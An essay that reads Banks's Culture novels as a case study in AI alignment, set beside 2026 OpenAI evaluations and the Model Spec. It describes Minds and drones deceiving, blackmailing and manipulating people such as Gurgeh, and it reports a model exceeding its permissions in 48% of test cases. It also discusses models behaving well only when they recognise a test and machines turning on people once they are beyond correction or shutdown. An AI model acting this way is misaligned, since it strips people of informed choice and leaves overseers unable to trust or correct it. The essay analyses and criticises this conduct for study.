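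In the same book, a group of Minds manipulates the Affront, a sadistic species, into seizing Culture warships to give the Culture an excuse to fight them. The plotters want to end the Affront's cruelty, so their values have not exactly failed, though their victims might think they had. In *Look to Windward*, the Mind of an Orbital suspects that warlike Culture Minds helped foreigners plot to destroy it, to stop the Culture from growing complacent.

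Some readers interpret the Culture as a dystopia because of such episodes. If intelligence made Minds good, they argue, the foreign superintelligences would be good too, and if the Culture knew how to design reliable Minds, none would drift. They conclude that the older Minds keep order by watching the others and being able to defeat them. A dissenter can work out that it would lose, so it conforms or leaves. On this view, the Culture still has whatever values its first Minds happened to have. That might explain why it intervenes abroad so half-heartedly and refuses to Sublime.

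These readers are equally suspicious of the humans, who they think may have been shaped by genetic tampering or very subtle propaganda. Even a misfit like Gurgeh shares nearly all the Culture's values, and nobody among its trillions of citizens raises an army of clones, although the technology would allow it.

Others reply that any society has to hold some values fixed, or it will fall to the first group that wants to conquer it. Some think the Minds can reliably design machines less intelligent than themselves but not their equals, which would explain both the well-behaved drones and the occasional rogue Mind. Still others reply that scarcity makes people cruel, so citizens who have never known it would be gentle without any tampering.

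The missing clone armies are weak evidence, since Banks may just not have wanted to write about them. The foreign superintelligences and the rogue Minds are stronger evidence, because they are part of the story. But rule by force doesn't seem to fit the Culture's split over its great war with the Idirans. According to Banks, its ships and habitats voted separately before the war on whether to fight. The losing minority declared itself neutral, and many of its members never rejoined. Millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals still belong to this Peace faction, and the majority seems to have let them go. The dystopian reading also doesn't explain why the founding Minds' values were mostly kind, even if surveillance could preserve those values.

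### A destination without a route

In Banks's defence, a novelist can describe a good society without explaining how to build it. Amodei wanted an inspiring picture of where AI might lead, and such a picture can help people decide whether they want that future even if it doesn't show how likely they are to reach it. Banks also attributes the Minds' goodness to their design, the character of their makers and the restraint they impose on one another, rather than to intelligence alone, which is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. The objection is much stronger against anyone who treats the Culture as evidence that superintelligence will turn out well.

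### Whether more capable AI systems behave better

AI companies are now attempting the step that Banks skipped. If good conduct came with intelligence, each stronger model should behave better than the one before, and some results from 2026 fit that pattern. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the public product's safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, while the newer and more capable GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

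In realistic browsing and office work, OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data. These improvements are large, but they don't show that intelligence was the cause, because the two models also differ in their training, and OpenAI already knew about the problem and had good reason to work on it. Sol's record is also evidence against relying on inherited values alone, since it was trained on a vast amount of human writing and still ignored its limits almost half the time.

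Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and OpenAI says developers need ways of checking a model beyond reading its reasoning. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that a model can do better on tests of its conduct while becoming harder to supervise. This makes the good scores harder to interpret. A model might stay within its limits because it respects them or because it has recognised a test, and its reasoning is one of the few places a developer could see which.

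Such tests show even less about a superintelligence. Bostrom warns that a machine might cooperate with people only while doing so serves its goal, then act against them. A Mind behaves well even though no human supervisor could retrain it or shut it down. OpenAI tested Astra while people could still do both, so the results can't show how a system would behave once they no longer could.

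## Whether good Minds may deceive people and decide for them

Even if the Minds want the best for everyone, Special Circumstances still lies to Gurgeh, blackmails him and uses him to destroy a government. Many readers will share its aims but may feel uneasy about its methods.

### What Gurgeh chose

Gurgeh made some of the decisions himself. He chose to cheat, though the drone that offered to help was secretly working for Special Circumstances. On Eä he chose his own moves, accepted the wager with the judge and agreed to say publicly that he had lost.

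Gurgeh did not freely choose to go. He hesitated when Contact first asked him, and gave in only when Mawhrin-Skel threatened to expose him. He also couldn't discuss the mission with his friends because, according to Horová, he had to promise not to tell anyone that Azad even existed.

Nobody told Gurgeh about the mission's real purpose or the threat to the emperor until the mission was over. He never found out that the drone that protected him had also blackmailed him.

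The evening in the slums is a harder case, because the suffering Gurgeh saw was real. But the drone chose what to show him and when, at a point when he was about to lose and didn't much mind. True information can still manipulate someone if whoever gives it hides their reason for doing so.

Horová describes the drone as a puppeteer and Gurgeh as its pawn. Banks called the last full chapter "The Passed Pawn", after the chess term for a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop from becoming a queen. Such a piece can decide a game, but a player still has to move it. In a 2011 article that Horová quotes, Dalene Labuschagne goes further and argues that the autonomy the Culture offers "is an illusion". In her reading, Gurgeh only imagines that he controls events.

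One man's dealings with a secret service are weak evidence for that conclusion. Leach (2018), in *Iain M. Banks*, discusses a case that suggests otherwise. In "The State of the Art", a Culture citizen named Linter decides to stay on Earth for good. His ship disagrees, but it can't reasonably conclude that he is mad, so it does as he asks. So the Minds can respect a choice they dislike, though Gurgeh's experience suggests that they may stop doing so when they need something badly enough.

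One reply to the critics is that Gurgeh got what he wanted. He had complained that games without stakes were losing their pleasure, and Horová writes that Azad leaves him thrilled and excited at last. On this view, the Minds understood him better than he understood himself. That may be true, but his longing for danger did not mean he had agreed to be blackmailed. Other people were in danger too, and many of them died in the castle.

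Gurgeh's feelings afterwards don't settle the matter. In Horová's account, his sympathy shifts back towards the emperor when he learns the truth about the threat, and he realises how little his skill had to do with the real contest. Even if he had been perfectly content, that could show that the journey did him good, but not that he had agreed to it. He would also be approving of a story that left out who blackmailed him.

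Horová thinks the manipulation could work only if Gurgeh didn't know about it, and this is the best defence of the secrecy. But Contact could have told him that the mission had a purpose it couldn't reveal, and let him refuse. Patients in a blinded drug trial give this kind of consent when they agree in advance not to know which treatment they are getting.

### Whether results justify intervention

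In a 2010 email interview, which Roberts (2014) published in *Strange Horizons*, Banks said he came up with the Culture while preparing to write *Use of Weapons*. He wanted the novel's mercenary hero to be on the side of the good guys, so he needed employers whose dirty work was justified. The justification, he said, always had "something to do with statistics". The Culture had to be able to prove, not merely assert, that it was generally doing the right thing when it interfered in other societies without permission.

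Such a proof would require comparing the societies that Contact changed with similar ones that it left alone. A high success rate would not be enough, because one failure can outweigh many successes. If 99 interventions each saved ten million lives and the hundredth started a war that killed two billion people, about a billion more people would be dead than if the Culture had never intervened.

Banks wrote about a failure on this scale in *Look to Windward*. Contact secretly encourages a movement for equality among the Chelgrians, a species with a strict caste system. This leads to a civil war in which billions die, according to Alan Jacobs's essay in The New Atlantis. Roberts asked Banks whether this meant that the statistical approach was fundamentally flawed. Banks answered that nobody gets it right every time. He said the Culture admitted its mistake and added the war to its statistics,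 which made it more cautious in later interventions.

That is more than many governments do after a disaster. But it doesn't help the dead Chelgrians, and the Culture still judges its own actions. One of its agents in *Use of Weapons* is less confident than Banks. She tells the mercenary that Special Circumstances thinks it can prove it is right, but "can never be sure".

The operation against Azad has a lot in its favour by Banks's standard. The empire's rulers starved and sterilised people they looked down on, and watched torture for entertainment. At one party Gurgeh attends, the musicians play a flute made from a female's thigh bone, removed without anaesthetic, and a stringed instrument whose every string has strangled a person. Leaving the empire alone would also have done harm, because there would have been more victims for as long as it lasted.

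The way the empire ended counts against the Culture. Gurgeh says the ship told him that the Culture "didn't even bother" to go in and sort the empire out. Horová finds the remark chilling and doubts that the Azadians really benefited. When a state that runs everything collapses, its subjects may face famine and civil war. More charitably, the Culture may have held back out of respect. Banks writes that Contact prefers to help other civilisations develop their own potential rather than turn them into miniature Cultures. Even so, the Culture could have sent food and doctors without governing anyone.

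Banks leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the result. He doesn't say how many people died after the empire fell or whether its poor and females were any better off a few years later, and no Mind produces the statistics. Readers also can't see what would have happened without Gurgeh, and Horová mentions that unrest was already brewing in the capital. Jacobs adds that the Minds seem to know from the start that they don't fully understand Azad's politics.

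Even the evidence of the empire's cruelty comes from the narrator, a drone that took part in the operation and admits to making up some of the story. Few readers will think it invented the torture channels, but the Culture would need a more independent witness than its own secret agent to justify what it did. Although the novel makes it easy to believe that the empire deserved to fall, it is very hard to check whether the empire's people were better off afterwards.

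Jacobs describes the Culture as a liberal utopia with "dark places". He compares Special Circumstances with the child in Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas". The people of Omelas are happy on condition that one child stays locked in a closet in misery. Jacobs thinks Banks is also asking how much suffering by a few people would be acceptable for the contentment of billions.

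The comparison is only partly fair. The Azadians were suffering long before the Culture found them, and the Culture's wealth doesn't depend on their misery. Banks insisted in the interview that nobody could find the Culture's downtrodden masses because it has none. But he also said that the Culture can't satisfy its need to feel useful from within, and has to go out into the galaxy to justify its high opinion of itself. He admitted that at its worst it resembles a lady of the manor taking baskets of food to the peasants.

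Jacobs draws a harsher conclusion, that "Utopia requires enemies". If he is right, the Culture has a conflict of interest, because it needs other societies to rescue and also decides which of them need rescuing.

### Votes and pets

The Minds are gentler at home, but people's standing beside them is unclear. Banks writes that the status of humans and drones on a starship is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

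In his account of politics, by contrast, a Mind's vote in a referendum counts for no more than a human's. Anyone may call for a ballot at any time, and everyone with a reasonable claim to be affected may take part in ballots on local matters. The few human officials mostly serve in turn and act as go-betweens, and the Culture tries to give people less power the more they want it.

The two descriptions are easier to reconcile because some of the votes decide very little. Banks concedes that a ship's nature limits what its passengers can sensibly vote on. Even the most arrogant ships, he writes, "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova, or more parkland on board. On an Orbital, the Hub Mind may have only one vote, but it runs the network on which citizens argue about their decisions. It also carries out those decisions and controls nearly all the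 means of doing so.

Leach compares the relationship between Minds and people to that of parents and children. Culture citizens carry terminals, small devices that connect them to the machines. If someone falls off a cliff, the terminal can relay the scream in time for a drone to catch them. Terminals also let the machines keep track of people. Culture stories in which things go wrong tend to begin with someone leaving a terminal behind, as a child in a fairy tale might leave the path. People can tell the Minds to stop listening, and Jacobs thinks the Minds comply, at least for a while.

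Secrecy is a more serious limit on voting. The Culture's citizens voted on whether to go to war with the Idirans, but they could hardly have voted on whether to overthrow the Empire of Azad if Contact was keeping the empire's existence from them.

### Yudkowsky's case against even honest Minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about superintelligent AI, praises *The Player of Games* as the quintessential Culture novel in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008). But he thinks the Culture has gone wrong in a way that the Minds can't fix by being more open or otherwise behaving well.

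He compares it with C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children arrive in the magical land of Narnia and fight the White Witch, who has imposed an endless winter. But Aslan, a talking lion, gathers the army before they take charge, and he defeats her himself. Yudkowsky thinks the children have little effect on the outcome, and that the plot would make more sense if they led the army themselves. He thinks the Minds have similarly taken the main part in the Culture's story.

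Yudkowsky complains about how little the Minds leave for people to do, not about meddling, since a better-organised society could forbid powerful minds to interfere with weaker ones without their consent. Anyone in the Culture who wants something asks a Mind, which provides it and never tells them to work it out for themselves. People don't seem to get any smarter over their four-century lives. Contact's good works are meant to give them a purpose, but a Mind could do the same work better and faster. Yudkowsky adds that rescuing victims can't give life a lasting meaning, because one day there may be no victims left.

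He asks readers whether they would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds above them. He expects some to object that the Culture couldn't have all this without the Minds, and he replies that anyone who says so has conceded that the Minds are a necessary evil.

Yudkowsky would prefer existing people to grow in intelligence first, at whatever pace is good for them, and eventually become Minds. They could then decide what kind of galaxy to create and who should live in it. New people might be Minds from the start, or have emotions that let them live beside greater minds without feeling overshadowed. He wants the first superintelligence to have no subjective experience, if possible, because creating a new kind of conscious being can't be undone. He says he would not make that decision for humanity.

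This criticism only partly fits Gurgeh. Special Circumstances needs him, and he wins his games himself. But the drone visits Nicosar on the last night, and after that the outcome doesn't depend on Gurgeh's play alone.

Banks was less troubled by people being second best. He told Roberts that people in the Culture make art because they enjoy it, knowing that almost any Mind could do it better. Plenty of people still play chess even though computers can beat the world champion. This is a good answer to the worry about achievement, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's other question, who should shape the future, because chess players still have a say in how their society is run.

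A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay gives a stronger defence of the Minds. The reader argues that people who wanted power and glory have destroyed whole societies throughout history, and that humans need something like the Minds to protect them from usurpers. Azad is an example of what such people can build. Banks writes that megalomaniacs in the Culture usually end up playing elaborate games in which they can do no harm. If one acquires a starship and sets off to become emperor of some backward planet, Contact can follow and intervene.

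Another comment points out that Yudkowsky's own plan would make this problem worse. Somebody would want to increase their intelligence faster than everyone else, and the first person to become a Mind could replace everyone else as the main character. To prevent this, someone would have to limit how intelligent people may become and enforce the limit. A superintelligence with no inner life might do this without becoming a rival character in people's story, but they would still depend on a machine they couldn't overrule. The need to restrain tyrants is a good reason to have a powerful guardian, but it doesn't by itself justify letting the guardian run a secret foreign policy.

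### What AI developers' rules would forbid

AI developers have started to publish rules on how their systems should treat people. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Two of its five values bear directly on Gurgeh. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the value of honesty and transparency requires a model to tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts. The value of human agency requires it to make people better able to understand their situation and run their own lives.

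A model that kept to these values could not pose as an embittered outcast and then as a harmless library machine. It could not blackmail Gurgeh, because the threat was meant to take a choice away from him. It also could not present the mission as diplomacy while knowing the aim was to destroy the empire.

The revised Spec also rejects the excuse that Gurgeh would have wanted the challenge. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on paternalism, under which a model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked and help the user reflect. But if it expects the user to make some choice later, it may not act as though the user had already made it. The same passage warns against a model privately deciding what a future society should choose, which is close to what the Minds did for the Azadians.

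Under these rules, the drone could still have shown Gurgeh the slums, but it would have had to tell him why and leave him free to draw a different conclusion.

The threat to Nicosar probably falls under an older rule. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a red line against using its models to facilitate severe harms such as acts of violence, and Mowshowitz reports that the revision leaves the red lines unchanged. Provoking a violent ruler by threatening to invade would be hard to reconcile with that rule. Under the revised text, models also may not get around a prohibition by delegating, so a Mind couldn't avoid the rule by sending a drone.

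The rules are less clear about people who, like Gurgeh, are not the user. The drone takes its orders from Special Circumstances, which has ordered it to deceive him. Under the Spec, models should attend to the circumstances of people affected by their work. But a user can now override a separate rule on controlling and communicating side effects, so an organisation that didn't want to hear about the aftermath of an empire's collapse could switch it off.

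Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue. The Culture has no laws and also relies on its machines' character. This is risky because a kind machine may decide that ending an empire's cruelty justifies one lie. A developer who relies on character has to make honesty part of that character, so that the machine won't give up honesty whenever the cause seems good enough.

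OpenAI's rules differ most from the Culture on who makes the final decision. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models that use good judgment in cases their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. In Mowshowitz's summary, a model should warn people when they are making a mistake but then let them make it, and it should support attempts to correct it or shut it down. No passenger could shut down a Mind, so these rules would exclude even a Mind that had never lied, if it kept the power that Minds have in the Culture.
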